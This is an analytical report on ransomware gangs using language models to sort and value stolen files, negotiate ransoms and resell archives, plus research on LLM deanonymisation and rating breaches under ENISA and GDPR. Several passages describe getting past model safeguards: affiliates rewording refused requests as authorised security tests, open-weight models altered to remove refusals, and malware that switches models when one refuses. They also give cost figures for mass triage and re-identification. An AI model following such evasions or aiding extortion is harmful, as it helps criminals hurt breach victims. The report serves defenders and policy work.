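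A victim can answer a demand based on revenue by saying that the figures are out of date or that it has no cash to spare. A demand based on the stolen files is harder to answer, because the victim has to discuss the files and its own investigators may need weeks to establish what was stolen. The unnamed lender could have hoped that the hashed identifiers were safe, but the group's reply explained why they were not, and any database engineer at the company could confirm the explanation.

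Removing doubt about what was stolen does not always help the thief. A company that doesn't know what was taken may imagine something worse than what happened. If the thief sends it an accurate inventory of dull files, the company learns that the damage is limited and can more confidently refuse to pay. A company can also check the thief's description by running a model over its own copy of the files, if it knows which ones the thief took. Detailed analysis therefore gives the most leverage to thieves who have something damaging.

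Analysis also does not raise *q*, because the victim still cannot check that the thieves have deleted their copies. FulcrumSec tries to look like a group that keeps its promises. In the Novo Nordisk case, it withheld personal data and information about machinery in the company's factories, and called this harm reduction. GuidePoint sees such gestures as an attempt to appear magnanimous. They may help persuade the next victim that the group will keep its word if paid, but they also leave the group with unpublished data it could sell.

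The reports for journalists and researchers are meant to increase *L* itself. A reporter with a deadline is more likely to cover a theft if someone has already sorted the files and pointed out the worst of them. Lawyers can also use such material, because to win a negligence case they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.net that Novo Nordisk's security was "absolutely catastrophic", which Uren reads as an attempt to attract class-action lawyers.

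Kim (2026) reported in *Novo Nordisk Sued Over Data Hack Tied To Extortionist Group* that a proposed class action for negligence followed on 17 June, the day after the leak. The group's publicity may have encouraged the lawsuit, but Novo Nordisk had announced the breach six days earlier, and companies often face such lawsuits after an announcement alone. A court would want better evidence than an extortionist's word, so the thieves' account is probably more useful to lawyers as a guide to which documents to request from the company.

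This kind of pressure works best before the victim has told anyone about the breach. Once a company has informed regulators, customers and the press, it has already suffered part of the loss that a payment might have prevented, so *L* is smaller. That would explain why FulcrumSec complained bitterly that Novo Nordisk had stalled until its announcement. FulcrumSec says that both Novo Nordisk and MAG refused to pay. It is still unclear whether detailed analysis raises payments in general.

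### DragonForce's lawyers

DragonForce, a ransomware group that appeared in 2023, seems to use language models for a different kind of pressure. It has claimed in negotiations and in advertisements for new partners that it has legal counsel on staff. This suggests to victims that the group knows which authorities they must notify and how they could be sued. GuidePoint considers the claim almost certainly false and thinks the lawyer is a language model. It offers less evidence for this than it does for FulcrumSec, since it includes none of DragonForce's messages and does not explain how it recognised a model's work.

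A gang can use a model to find real rules to cite. For example, American banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious enough incident has occurred, and companies listed in the United States must disclose an incident within four business days of judging it to be material. A threat that quotes these deadlines sounds expert, but the gang usually cannot know whether they have started, because each starts when the victim reaches a conclusion about the incident. Anyone could look up these rules, but claiming to employ lawyers makes the gang sound as if it also knows the victim's own position.

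FulcrumSec took its explanation of the customer key from the victim's own database, so the victim could not dismiss it by asking an expert. A victim could dismiss DragonForce's legal threats by asking its own lawyer, who knows the rules and can find out the facts. The bluff is more dangerous for a small company without a lawyer. It could ask a language model instead, but the answer might be just as confident and just as poorly informed as the threats.

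## Sorting services, resale and whether victims pay more

FulcrumSec analyses the data from its own thefts. Most ransomware groups work more like franchises, an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. An operator writes the program that locks victims' files. It also runs a leak site, where the gang publishes data from victims who refuse to pay. Affiliates break into companies and give the operator a share of each ransom. If the operator also offered a service that sorts stolen data, affiliates could use it without knowing anything about language models. In 2026 a group called TITAN began to advertise one.

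### TITAN's 700 gigabytes an hour

The ransomware group TITAN appeared in April 2026 and lets affiliates keep 90 per cent of each ransom, according to Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026). According to *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, TITAN says its AI module sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the files that would most damage the victim's reputation and looks for signs of tax evasion. The group says the module then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. It also says it runs the module on its own machines and can process up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* calls the claims unverified.

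At the claimed speed, TITAN would need nearly 1,000 graphics processors to read 700 gigabytes of plain text with a small model. This assumes that each processor reads 50,000 tokens a second, which is generous. A token of English takes up about four bytes, so the text would contain 175 billion tokens, and reading it in an hour would require about 49 million tokens a second.

But most of a company's data is not text. A one-megabyte presentation may contain only two pages of words, and the rest is pictures and formatting. If the average file is one megabyte, 700 gigabytes is 700,000 files, the same number as in the archive used earlier to compare reading costs. The table shows how much work different kinds of reading would take. The costs assume GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.10 per million tokens read and exclude the cost of its answers.

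| What the model reads | Tokens | Tokens per second, to finish in an hour | Cost at a hosted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, if it were all text | 175 billion | 49 million | $17,500 |
| The first 1,000 tokens of every file | 700 million | 194,000 | $70 |
| The first 1,000 tokens of one file in ten | 70 million | 19,000 | $7 |
| Only the file names, at 20 tokens each | 14 million | 3,900 | $1.40 |

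Four graphics processors could read the start of every file in an hour. Breached.Company (2026) reports that TITAN claims to have dedicated servers with graphics processors, so it could do this if that claim is true. The group's claim about the gigabytes could therefore be true even if its model reads only a tiny part of them. Such a module would recognise a contract from its first page but miss a damaging clause on page 30.

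The speed also matters less than the advertisement suggests, because a module that took all night would be almost as useful to an affiliate. Copying 700 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 93 minutes, and negotiations often last for days.

The ransom calculation has the same weakness as the one in the 2025 Claude Code campaign, because a company's accounts show how much it can pay but not how much it is willing to pay. The search for tax evasion could be more effective. Novo Nordisk weakened FulcrumSec's threat by announcing the theft itself, but this wouldn't protect a company that has cheated on its taxes, because it fears the authorities more than the thieves. TITAN accused one firm of systematic tax evasion in the title of a leak-site post recorded by the security company SOCRadar, but the accusation is unproven. Lawful and unlawful tax arrangements can look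 alike in a set of accounts, so a model searching for evasion will probably raise many false alarms.

The module does not seem to have attracted many affiliates so far. IntelFusions' *Small ransomware crew Titan turns its aim on Italy* (2026) attributes 24 claimed victims to Titan between April and late August. Nine were Italian companies listed on a single day, none of which had confirmed an attack. The Gentlemen, a rival service that also lets affiliates keep 90 per cent, listed 35 victims in its first quarter and 182 in its second, according to GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026). The Gentlemen's own chats show that it did this without a sorting module.

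### The Gentlemen's leaked plans

In May 2026 someone offered to sell The Gentlemen's internal data for $10,000. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 leaked messages, dating from November 2025 to the end of April 2026.

One member, Protagor, suggested renting graphics processors and running Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, over hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), he wanted the model to find login panels and work out further ways into victims' systems. The sorting could therefore have uses besides finding material for extortion. Protagor admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) concludes that the idea apparently stayed theoretical.

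The group did use AI for programming, and its administrator said he had built its control panel in three days with AI help. Members had MANSPIDER, an ordinary program that searches shared folders for sensitive words, to find valuable files. Protagor's problem was a lack of know-how rather than the price of reading the files. A ready-made service would solve this, so TITAN's offer makes commercial sense even if its module is less impressive than TITAN claims.

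SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes a second exposure, in October 2026, of servers that affiliates of those two groups had left open. The logs contained 8,257 messages in 133 sessions with AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The models carried out the break-ins while a person wrote the instructions and reviewed every step. The affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations and used AI to keep notes on victims, stolen passwords and progress.

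The affiliates did their triage before the theft by giving priority to finance, personnel, legal and executive files. In terms of the reading rule, this raised *p*, the chance that a file is useful, and reduced how much anyone had to sort later. The published findings describe AI running intrusions but not working through a stolen archive. Elsewhere, however, Arete has observed INC using AI to analyse stolen data.

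Some criminals have built the valuation into their malware. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that has an AI model rank a victim's assets by value. The program can switch to another model if one refuses, or skip the ranking. Its makers evidently found the ranking useful but did not want the theft to depend on it.

### A $500,000 demand in Israel

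In November 2026 Israel's Channel 12 reported that hackers had used an AI agent to read stolen files and to bargain. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), Russian hackers copied about half a million files from a major Israeli company, including financial reports, bank details and personal information about senior executives. At GPT-6 Luna's price, sorting that many short files would cost about $75. When the hackers asked how much they could demand, the agent estimated that the company could afford about $500,000 and helped them write a demand for that amount.

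The company's representative replied that his manager would not approve anything close to that. He said experts had told the company that such an attack typically cost $60,000 to $80,000, and that he was willing to negotiate. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which concluded that the company was open to a deal and advised them to present the payment as "insurance" against the damage from publication rather than as a penalty.

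Israel National News does not report whether the company paid. The agent read the reply correctly, but this was easy because the representative had said he would negotiate. An experienced extortionist would hardly have needed the help. In one negotiation in the Gentlemen's leak, the demand started at $250,000 and the victim agreed to pay $190,000, a discount of 24 per cent. Nothing in Check Point's account suggests that a model did the bargaining. The agent's advice would have been more useful to hackers who had never negotiated a ransom.

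Other groups send victims an analysis of their legal risks. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, interviewed two lawyers at the firm Kennedys who had begun to see such analyses written by AI. The lawyers said the practice was recent, not yet widespread and limited so far to established groups. One analysis quoted the maximum possible fines regardless of what kind of data the thieves had taken.

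The lawyers could not tell whether the criminals had the documents they described. A model can write a plausible report without reading any stolen files, based on what a company of that type normally holds. A victim can test such a report by looking for details that only its own files contain. If the report names real folders, it also helps the victim's investigators work out what the thieves accessed.

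### Sorting on a private machine

Anthropic and OpenAI could ban the hackers described earlier and examine their requests. An open-weight model runs on the thief's own machine, so its maker can do neither and cannot recall copies already downloaded. The maker may have trained the model to refuse criminal requests, but anyone with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals. A member of The Gentlemen recommended a version of Qwen 3.5 altered in this way.

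That version has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Another member of The Gentlemen already had a machine that could run it, a powerful password-guessing server with an RTX 5090 graphics card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. At 5,000 tokens a second, the server could process the start of all 700,000 files in about 39 hours. TITAN's claim to use its own machines is easy to believe, even if the true speed was different.

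Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies told Samusenko that criminals build their own tools partly to reduce the risk of blocking and leaks. The company sells software for classifying business data, so it benefits if the threat seems serious, but its reasoning here is sound.

Even so, the affiliates whose servers SOCRadar found used commercial models through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many models. When a model refused, they usually reworded the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. Breaking into a network is difficult, so attackers benefit from using the strongest models, which developers keep on their own servers. A smaller model is enough for much of the sorting. Providers are therefore likely to keep some influence over AI-assisted break-ins but have little over the analysis that follows.

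Most of what outsiders know about criminals' use of AI comes from providers' records, leaked chats and carelessly exposed servers. A gang that sorts files on a private machine leaves no provider records, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that few gangs do it.

### Why old archives are worth more

A gang can also search data that it stole years ago. Police found in 2024 that LockBit had kept data even from victims who had paid to have it deleted, and RUSI thinks other groups are unlikely to delete stolen data either. RUSI says the largest build-up of stolen data began around 2022, when it became normal for gangs to steal data before locking files.

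In March 2026 a dark-web market called Leak Bazaar opened to make money from data stolen in ransomware attacks. RUSI thinks such platforms could create a large second-hand market if they last.

Suppose an archive of 700,000 files contains 14 useful ones, each worth $500 when new, or $7,000 in all. Having people read the archive would have cost $467,000, so the thief left it unread. Four years later, the useful files have lost 80 per cent of their value, leaving them worth $1,400. At the 2026 price given earlier, a small model can sort the archive for about $105. If it marks 700 files for a person to check, at two minutes each and $20 an hour, the checking costs about $467. The thief can now make a profit of roughly $830.

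The profit depends on how selective the model is. If it marks 7,000 files instead of 700, checking them costs about $4,700 and the thief loses money. Old archives will therefore mainly attract thieves looking for things a model can recognise reliably.

Passwords and secret bids lose their value much sooner than birth dates and diagnoses. As an archive ages, a growing share of its remaining value therefore comes from information about people rather than about the company that lost it.

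A file stolen from one victim can also help attackers against another. The Gentlemen broke into a British software consultancy and found a document about its work for a company in Turkey. They used the consultancy's data before and during an attack on the Turkish company, although they got in through a vulnerable remote-access device. On their leak site, they named the consultancy as their "access broker" and encouraged the Turkish company to sue it. They noticed the connection while working on both companies, but a person can keep only a few victims in mind. A model with an index of company names could check all 276 pairs of archives from 24 victims.

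Victims may not know how many people have copies of their data. IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026) describes an affiliate who used The Gentlemen's tools against more than two dozen organisations, then published their data on his own leak site and kept the proceeds. He had about six terabytes on two servers. Muncaster's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (2026) also covers the case. Even an operator who intended to keep a promise to delete the data could not have guaranteed the deletion of copies on an affiliate's private servers.

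A buyer wants to see a stolen archive before paying, but a seller who shows it has given it away. An AI-written inventory helps because it describes the files without handing them over, although a dishonest seller can invent one just as easily. The same archive can also be sold to many buyers, but each one leaves less for the next to exploit. If everyone can sort stolen data cheaply, ordinary personal records may become too common to sell for much. Leak Bazaar could fail for these reasons, but the data it had sold would still be in circulation.

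Resale also weakens the case for paying a ransom. A thief who can profit from the files later has more reason to keep them, so paying does less to keep them from getting out. Cheap analysis could therefore make stolen data more dangerous and ransoms harder to collect.

### Payments in 2025 and 2026

Ransoms became harder to collect. GuidePoint used data from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, to compare the payments that two large groups, Akira and Qilin, received in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The averages below are the totals divided by the number of payments, because GuidePoint's 2025 average for Akira does not match the total it reports.

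| Group and period | Payments found | Total | Average | Victims listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira, first half of 2025 | 78 | over $42 million | $538,000 | no figure |
| Akira, first half of 2026 | 39 | $8.7 million | $223,000 | no figure |
| Qilin, first half of 2025 | 65 | $26.8 million | $412,000 | 326 |
| Qilin, first half of 2026 | 43 | $19.9 million | $463,000 | 659 |

Akira's income fell by almost 80 per cent, which GuidePoint attributes mainly to the end of one campaign. Akira had exploited a flaw in SonicWall remote-access devices and collected passwords that still worked after the devices' owners had fixed the flaw. This gave it hundreds of victims in 2025, but it found no comparable opportunity in 2026. The fall is therefore weak evidence about whether stolen data has become more or less useful.

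Qilin's figures are more informative, because it listed twice as many victims and received fewer payments. Gangs usually leave paying victims off their sites, so dividing payments by the sum of payments and listed victims gives a rough payment rate. By that measure, Qilin's rate fell from about 17 per cent to 6 per cent. Both figures are uncertain, since investigators miss some payments and gangs exaggerate some attacks. GuidePoint attributes the fall to victims now paying only when they have to, usually because the attackers have destroyed their backups.

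Akira and Qilin both steal and lock files. Figures for groups that only steal are scarcer. The best are GuidePoint's for Clop, given earlier, which show ten confirmed payments totaling about $15 million from the Cleo and Oracle thefts combined. For 2026, GuidePoint reports that groups such as FulcrumSec can collect ransoms without locking anything, but it gives no totals for them. It also cites Coveware's finding that payment rates for cyber extortion as a whole are falling from year to year.

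Criminals are encrypting files less often. According to Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt*, 78 per cent of extortion cases involved encryption in 2025, down from around 90 per cent or more in earlier years. GuidePoint explains that stealing data without encrypting it is cheaper and quieter, because the gang does not have to maintain encryption software or manage keys. If each attack costs less, a gang can accept being paid by a smaller share of victims. The spread of data extortion therefore does not show that victims pay more to keep stolen data from being published.

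Stealing data may not give some thieves enough leverage on its own. Hunters International, a ransomware group, stopped encrypting victims' files in 2025 and renamed itself World Leaks. Darktrace's *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (2026) describes a later World Leaks attack that encrypted a customer's data. That attack may reflect one affiliate's choice rather than a change in the group's policy.

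### Whether technology or business models matter more

RUSI argues that new business models, rather than new technology, have driven cybercrime. Ransomware grew in the late 2010s with techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade. Criminals switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay more, and tailored their demands to each victim. They also divided the work among specialists, built recognisable brands so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain, and took payment in cryptocurrency.

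According to RUSI, most criminals copy what works and innovate only when their income falls. Because they already have plenty of victims, RUSI expects AI to have its clearest effect on how they use stolen data, both in pressuring the original victim and in selling the data afterwards. It suggests that analysis could become another specialised service, which is what TITAN claims to offer, but it finds limited evidence that such uses are widespread. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware & IA*, says more definitely that extortionists now use AI to get value from stolen data. Both could be right if a few groups do this and most do not.

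Cryptocurrency is a weak point in RUSI's argument because it is a technology. Ransomware gangs needed a cheap way to collect money from strangers abroad, and their business model followed once cryptocurrency provided one. Cheap AI analysis could similarly make selling old archives of stolen data a workable business. So a new technology can matter a great deal even if criminals change their methods only for money.

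GuidePoint also disagrees with RUSI about access, which GuidePoint calls the main short-term influence on how many ransoms a group collects. Akira's results support GuidePoint, since its income rose and fell with a single flaw, but Qilin's support RUSI, since it listed twice as many victims without collecting more payments. The quality of the access may explain the difference. Akira used stolen passwords to enter networks that their owners thought were protected, and it could do so much damage there that many victims could not recover without paying.

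RUSI's reasoning gives some reason to expect more analysis in future. RUSI says criminals will not widely adopt AI agents unless their existing methods become much less profitable, and the fall in Qilin's payment rate is the kind of pressure that would make them look for new methods. The change may be slow, since RUSI still considers ordinary ransomware profitable and a group that earns almost $20 million in six months is not desperate.

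### People in the files

Ransom payments measure what companies will pay to prevent publication, so they are a poor guide to what happens to the people whose data was stolen. Suppose a hospital refuses to pay $500,000 and the gang publishes the records of 100,000 patients. If one patient in a hundred then loses $1,000 to fraud, the patients lose $1 million in total, and ransom statistics don't include any of it.

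Refusing to pay can increase this kind of harm, because gangs tend to publish the data of victims who refuse. GuidePoint counted 2,279 victims on leak sites in the second quarter of 2026, 43 per cent more than a year earlier. If each listing leads to publication, more people's data is becoming public while fewer companies pay, and anyone with a small model can search that data.

Falling payments don't show that harm is growing either. Victims may be refusing to pay because the stolen files are unimportant, as Coveware suggested for Cleo, or because they have better backups. Much of what gangs publish may go unread, since a fraudster who already has plenty of stolen identities gains little from another million. Refusing also deprives gangs of money for further attacks, which should protect people in the long run.

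Better evidence would have to come from the people whose records were stolen. Researchers could check whether fraud is more common among people whose records a gang had sorted and indexed than among people in similar leaks that nobody had organised. Police could also count how often thieves approach individuals directly. KELA reports that a screenshot in The Gentlemen's leak showed a message containing what looked like patient data and threatening to contact the people affected, which suggests that the group was at least trying this kind of pressure.

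## Rating a breach when coded data can be re-identified

A company that loses data has to decide quickly how serious the loss is. This is hard for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace people's names, as in the trial records stolen from Novo Nordisk. The theft may do the people in the records little harm or a great deal, depending on whether anyone can work out who they are. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a method for scoring how serious a breach is.

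### ENISA's formula

ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is a working document that experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities wrote with the agency. It rates a breach by its likely effect on the people in the data:

severity = data processing context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach.

The data processing context score runs from 1 to 4 and measures how much the data could hurt someone. Simple data such as contact details start at 1, behavioural data such as location at 2, financial data at 3 and sensitive data such as health records at 4. The assessor then adjusts for the source. A list of names and telephone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, 3 if from a pharmacy for diabetics, and 4 if it names undercover police officers.

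Ease of identification is scored as 0.25 (negligible), 0.5 (limited), 0.75 (significant) or 1 (maximum). The circumstances of the breach add as much as 0.5 each if outsiders have seen the data, if someone has altered it and if its owner can no longer get at it. Malicious intent adds another 0.5. The breach is rated low if the total is below 2, medium from 2, high from 3 and very high from 4.

Suppose a gang steals a bank's record of its customers' balances for the past month, with notes of their phone calls to the bank, and publishes everything. ENISA gives a month of balances a context score of 3. Publication to an unknown number of readers adds 0.5, and malicious intent adds another 0.5. The bank had replaced the names with codes, and the gang did not get the list that links codes to names. If the bank judges identification to be negligible, the severity is

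3 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.75,

which is low. ENISA describes low severity as a few inconveniences, such as time spent re-entering information. If the bank instead decides that readers could identify customers from the notes, it scores the ease of identification at 0.75:

3 × 0.75 + 1 = 3.25.

This score is high, which means people may lose money or their jobs. The files and the theft are the same in both calculations. If the gang also had the list of names, the score would be 4, or very high.

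The table makes the same change for each type of data, again with 1 for the circumstances.

| Type of data | Context score | If identification is negligible | If identification is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1.25, low | 1.75, low |
| Behavioural | 2 | 1.5, low | 2.5, medium |
| Financial | 3 | 1.75, low | 3.25, high |
| Sensitive | 4 | 2, medium | 4, very high |

Ease of identification affects the score this much because ENISA multiplies by it. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, has an adapted version of ENISA's method that adds the three scores instead. If that version uses ENISA's scales, the same change in the ease of identification rating adds only half a point, whatever the data.

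Assessors using ENISA's formula can already take language models into account, because they are supposed to consider every means anyone is reasonably likely to use, including internet searches and comparison with other data. But ENISA's examples for coded data give a code a score of 0.25 if it reveals nothing and nobody can link it to other personal data without the list of names. A bank that followed these examples might look only at its codes and overlook the phone notes. Cheap analysis can also raise the context score, since ENISA increases it from 3 to 4 for financial data when there is enough to build a detailed profile of someone.

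### Naming people from what they wrote

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI had asked professionals how they used AI. It had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and had a model pick out the 24 that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for the publications. Li checked its most confident answers by hand and accepted six matches. Some of the matched publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

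Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Li had no list of true identities to check the answers against. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by starting with people who were not anonymous. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names and links, and an agent with web search tried to identify the person from the summary. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67 per cent) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

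In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A model wrote a short biography of each user. Software turned the biographies into lists of numbers, so that similar biographies had similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest candidates for each LinkedIn profile. One model chose among these, and a stronger one checked the choice and rated its confidence. When the team kept only the most confident answers, 99 per cent of its matches were right, and it found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method, which compares attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent at the same precision.

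The team acknowledges that these people were easier to find than most, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data.

Another of the team's estimates is more relevant to stolen data, where most people may have no public profile to match. Using Reddit accounts split into an earlier and a later half, the team estimated that its method would still find about 9 per cent of the matchable users at 90 per cent precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find. This estimate is fragile because the method could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match and stay that precise. The test included about 5,000 such people, too few to measure so low an error rate.

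Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined where re-identification attempts fail. They had a model write 822 interviews based on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. The five best model configurations each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which a thief could run without a provider that might refuse. Once a person appeared in the search results, the models got the name right 91 per cent of the time, but even the best configuration's searches found the right person for only 53 per cent of the interviews. When the strongest models reported high confidence, they were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time, so a thief could discard the doubtful names without checking them.

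### When there is nothing to match

A record with no name in it can identify someone only if another source has some of the same facts next to a name. Language models make it easier to find such a source and recognise the match, but they can't identify the person this way if no such source exists.

Success rates fall sharply when the people are less visible. Wen and Li also tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and verified matches for 43, or 3.4 per cent. They used a small model, so a stronger one might find more, but many of the interviewees had ordinary jobs and had probably published little about their work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations chosen for their private content. The agent identified one person out of at most 12 users.

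Ko and colleagues also tested structured records, which are closer to a bank's tables. They took the film ratings of 1,000 Netflix customers and gave the agent a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the scores and all the dates slightly changed. Given eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right customer 99 per cent of the time, and the older method did so more than 98 per cent of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 found 79 per cent and the older method 56 to 60 per cent, while Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method. Plenty of overlapping data was enough to identify people long before language models, so the new danger is mainly to people about whom a thief has only a few details or only text.

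The largest re-identification test had the lowest success rate. It used search records that the EU requires Google to share with rival search engines after removing identifying details. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week test. The team built profiles of 98,501 real people from conference programmes, sports results and similar public sources, and used a Google model to look for searches that fitted them. Google confirmed matches for 0.094 per cent, or about 93 people. Each match took about three hours and cost €105, which the team considers too little to deter an attacker.

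d'Entremont and colleagues call the risk insignificant because it is below a threshold of 0.47 per cent. That conclusion does not carry over to stolen data. The threshold takes account of contracts and audits that restrict the search engines, and a thief has signed nothing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, though it had no part in designing the study or choosing the attacks. The team also used only public information, and did not log in to social media or try to identify people they knew.

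More matching data can greatly increase the number of people re-identified. In an earlier test for Britain's statistics office, which d'Entremont and colleagues summarise, researchers tried to find 50 people in a labour survey. They found six using free sources and 12 after buying commercial data. In a second survey, they found one person using only addresses and 18 when they also had a code for each person's small local area.

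The same paper describes the test most relevant to the Novo Nordisk patients. Before language models could do such work, Branson and colleagues spent 170 hours trying to identify 500 people in an anonymised clinical trial report. They found six suspected matches, all low-confidence. A model could repeat those searches for a few dollars, but it might do no better because hardly anyone publishes their blood results.

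Thieves can also use data that is not public. Someone with a pharmacy's stolen customer list, including names, can compare it with a hospital's coded records to try to identify patients. The theft from the pharmacy can therefore make the hospital's data easier to re-identify, and the hospital may never hear about it.

This makes it hard to choose a single score for ease of identification. If one person in a thousand is easy to name, a score of 0.25 is about right for the other 999 but far too low for that one. ENISA tells assessors to use the highest score that applies, but does not say whether they should do so when it applies to only a small minority of the people. A high score would mean sending everyone else an alarming letter about a very small risk.

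### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell those people if the risk is likely to be high. ENISA, writing before the GDPR, suggested that its severity level could be used to decide when to tell people, but left the cut-off to the authorities. If the cut-off were "high", the bank in the example would write to its customers only if it had scored identification as significant.

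The definition of personal data involves a similar judgement. For an organisation that holds coded records without the list of names, the records are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to identify the people in them, given the cost, time and technology available. It is harder to argue that nobody would try when an attempt costs 50 cents.

This argument is harder to make for health records. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the European notification guidelines treat harm as likely when a breach involves special categories of data, which include health, religion and political opinions.

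These rules may change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations have to report (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), but no obligation had changed by early November. They would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). If the final law raises the threshold for reporting, an organisation's own estimate of how easily people can be identified will matter more, because the authority will not see the breaches that organisations have rated too low.

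Under American health privacy rules, a hospital that wants to treat a breach as harmless must show a low probability that the data has been compromised. One factor it must assess is how likely the data is to be re-identified.

People who sue in US federal court must show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court allowed the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies to claim damages for this, but not the rest, because a risk of future harm was not enough by itself. In breach cases, courts often ask whether the thief targeted the data, whether anyone has misused part of it and how sensitive it is. A person in a coded file also has to explain how the thief could identify her. She can use the experiments to show that this could happen, but under *TransUnion* she can't get damages for the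 possibility alone.

### What "no evidence of misuse" shows

Companies often tell their customers that they have no evidence that anyone has misused the stolen data. How much comfort this gives depends on how likely the company was to find such evidence. Let *m* be the chance, before anyone looked, that someone had misused the data, and *d* the chance that the company would have noticed by now if they had. If the company has found nothing, the chance of misuse is

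*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

Suppose *m* is 30 per cent. If the company would notice nine in ten cases of misuse, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. If it would notice only one in ten, the chance falls only to 28 per cent. The lower detection rate is more realistic in the weeks after a theft, when most companies send their letters. A bank may notice fraud on its own accounts, but it cannot see a loan that a criminal takes out elsewhere in a customer's name.

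The statement also covers only the past. Thieves keep and resell old archives, so somebody may first read the files years later, with better models and more data to match them against. For one of the scientists Li studied, the model found papers by much the same group of authors, but the project described in the interview had apparently not been published yet. Li expects the interview to become identifiable when the project's paper appears.

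A company could help its customers more by telling them what it checked, for how long, and which kinds of misuse it would have missed.

### Stolen files that are still encrypted

Encryption is the usual reason for not telling people about a theft. Under the GDPR, an organisation does not have to inform the people affected if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. Most American states have a similar exemption, which generally does not apply if the thief also took the key. ENISA is more cautious and only adds a note to the rating, without changing the score, if strong encryption protects the data and the key is safe.

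These exemptions make sense if the encryption stays secure for longer than the data stays sensitive. A few years of protection is enough for a password but not for a diagnosis. The organisation can't protect the stolen copy by moving its own systems to stronger encryption.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the American standards agency NIST. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography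 in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

An organisation that lost encrypted files in the past knows which algorithms it used, but it cannot tell from the statement whether they are among the weak ones. It has no basis yet for declaring the files exposed, though it has less reason than before to call them permanently safe. Under the European guidelines, if someone later obtains the key or finds a flaw in the encryption software, the organisation has to assess the risk again and may have to notify people after all. To reassess the risk, it needs a record of what was stolen and how the files were encrypted, and many organisations will not have kept one for a theft they never had to report.

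### What victims can do

A breached organisation can use a language model to find out what its stolen files contained. At two minutes a file, it would take 324 people reading without a break to finish 700,000 files in the 72 hours that the GDPR allows. A small model can make a first pass over that many short files for about $105, leaving time for people to check what it flags. This works only if the organisation knows which files the thief copied. Detailed logs cost money to store, but without them the organisation has to assume that the thief took everything they could access.

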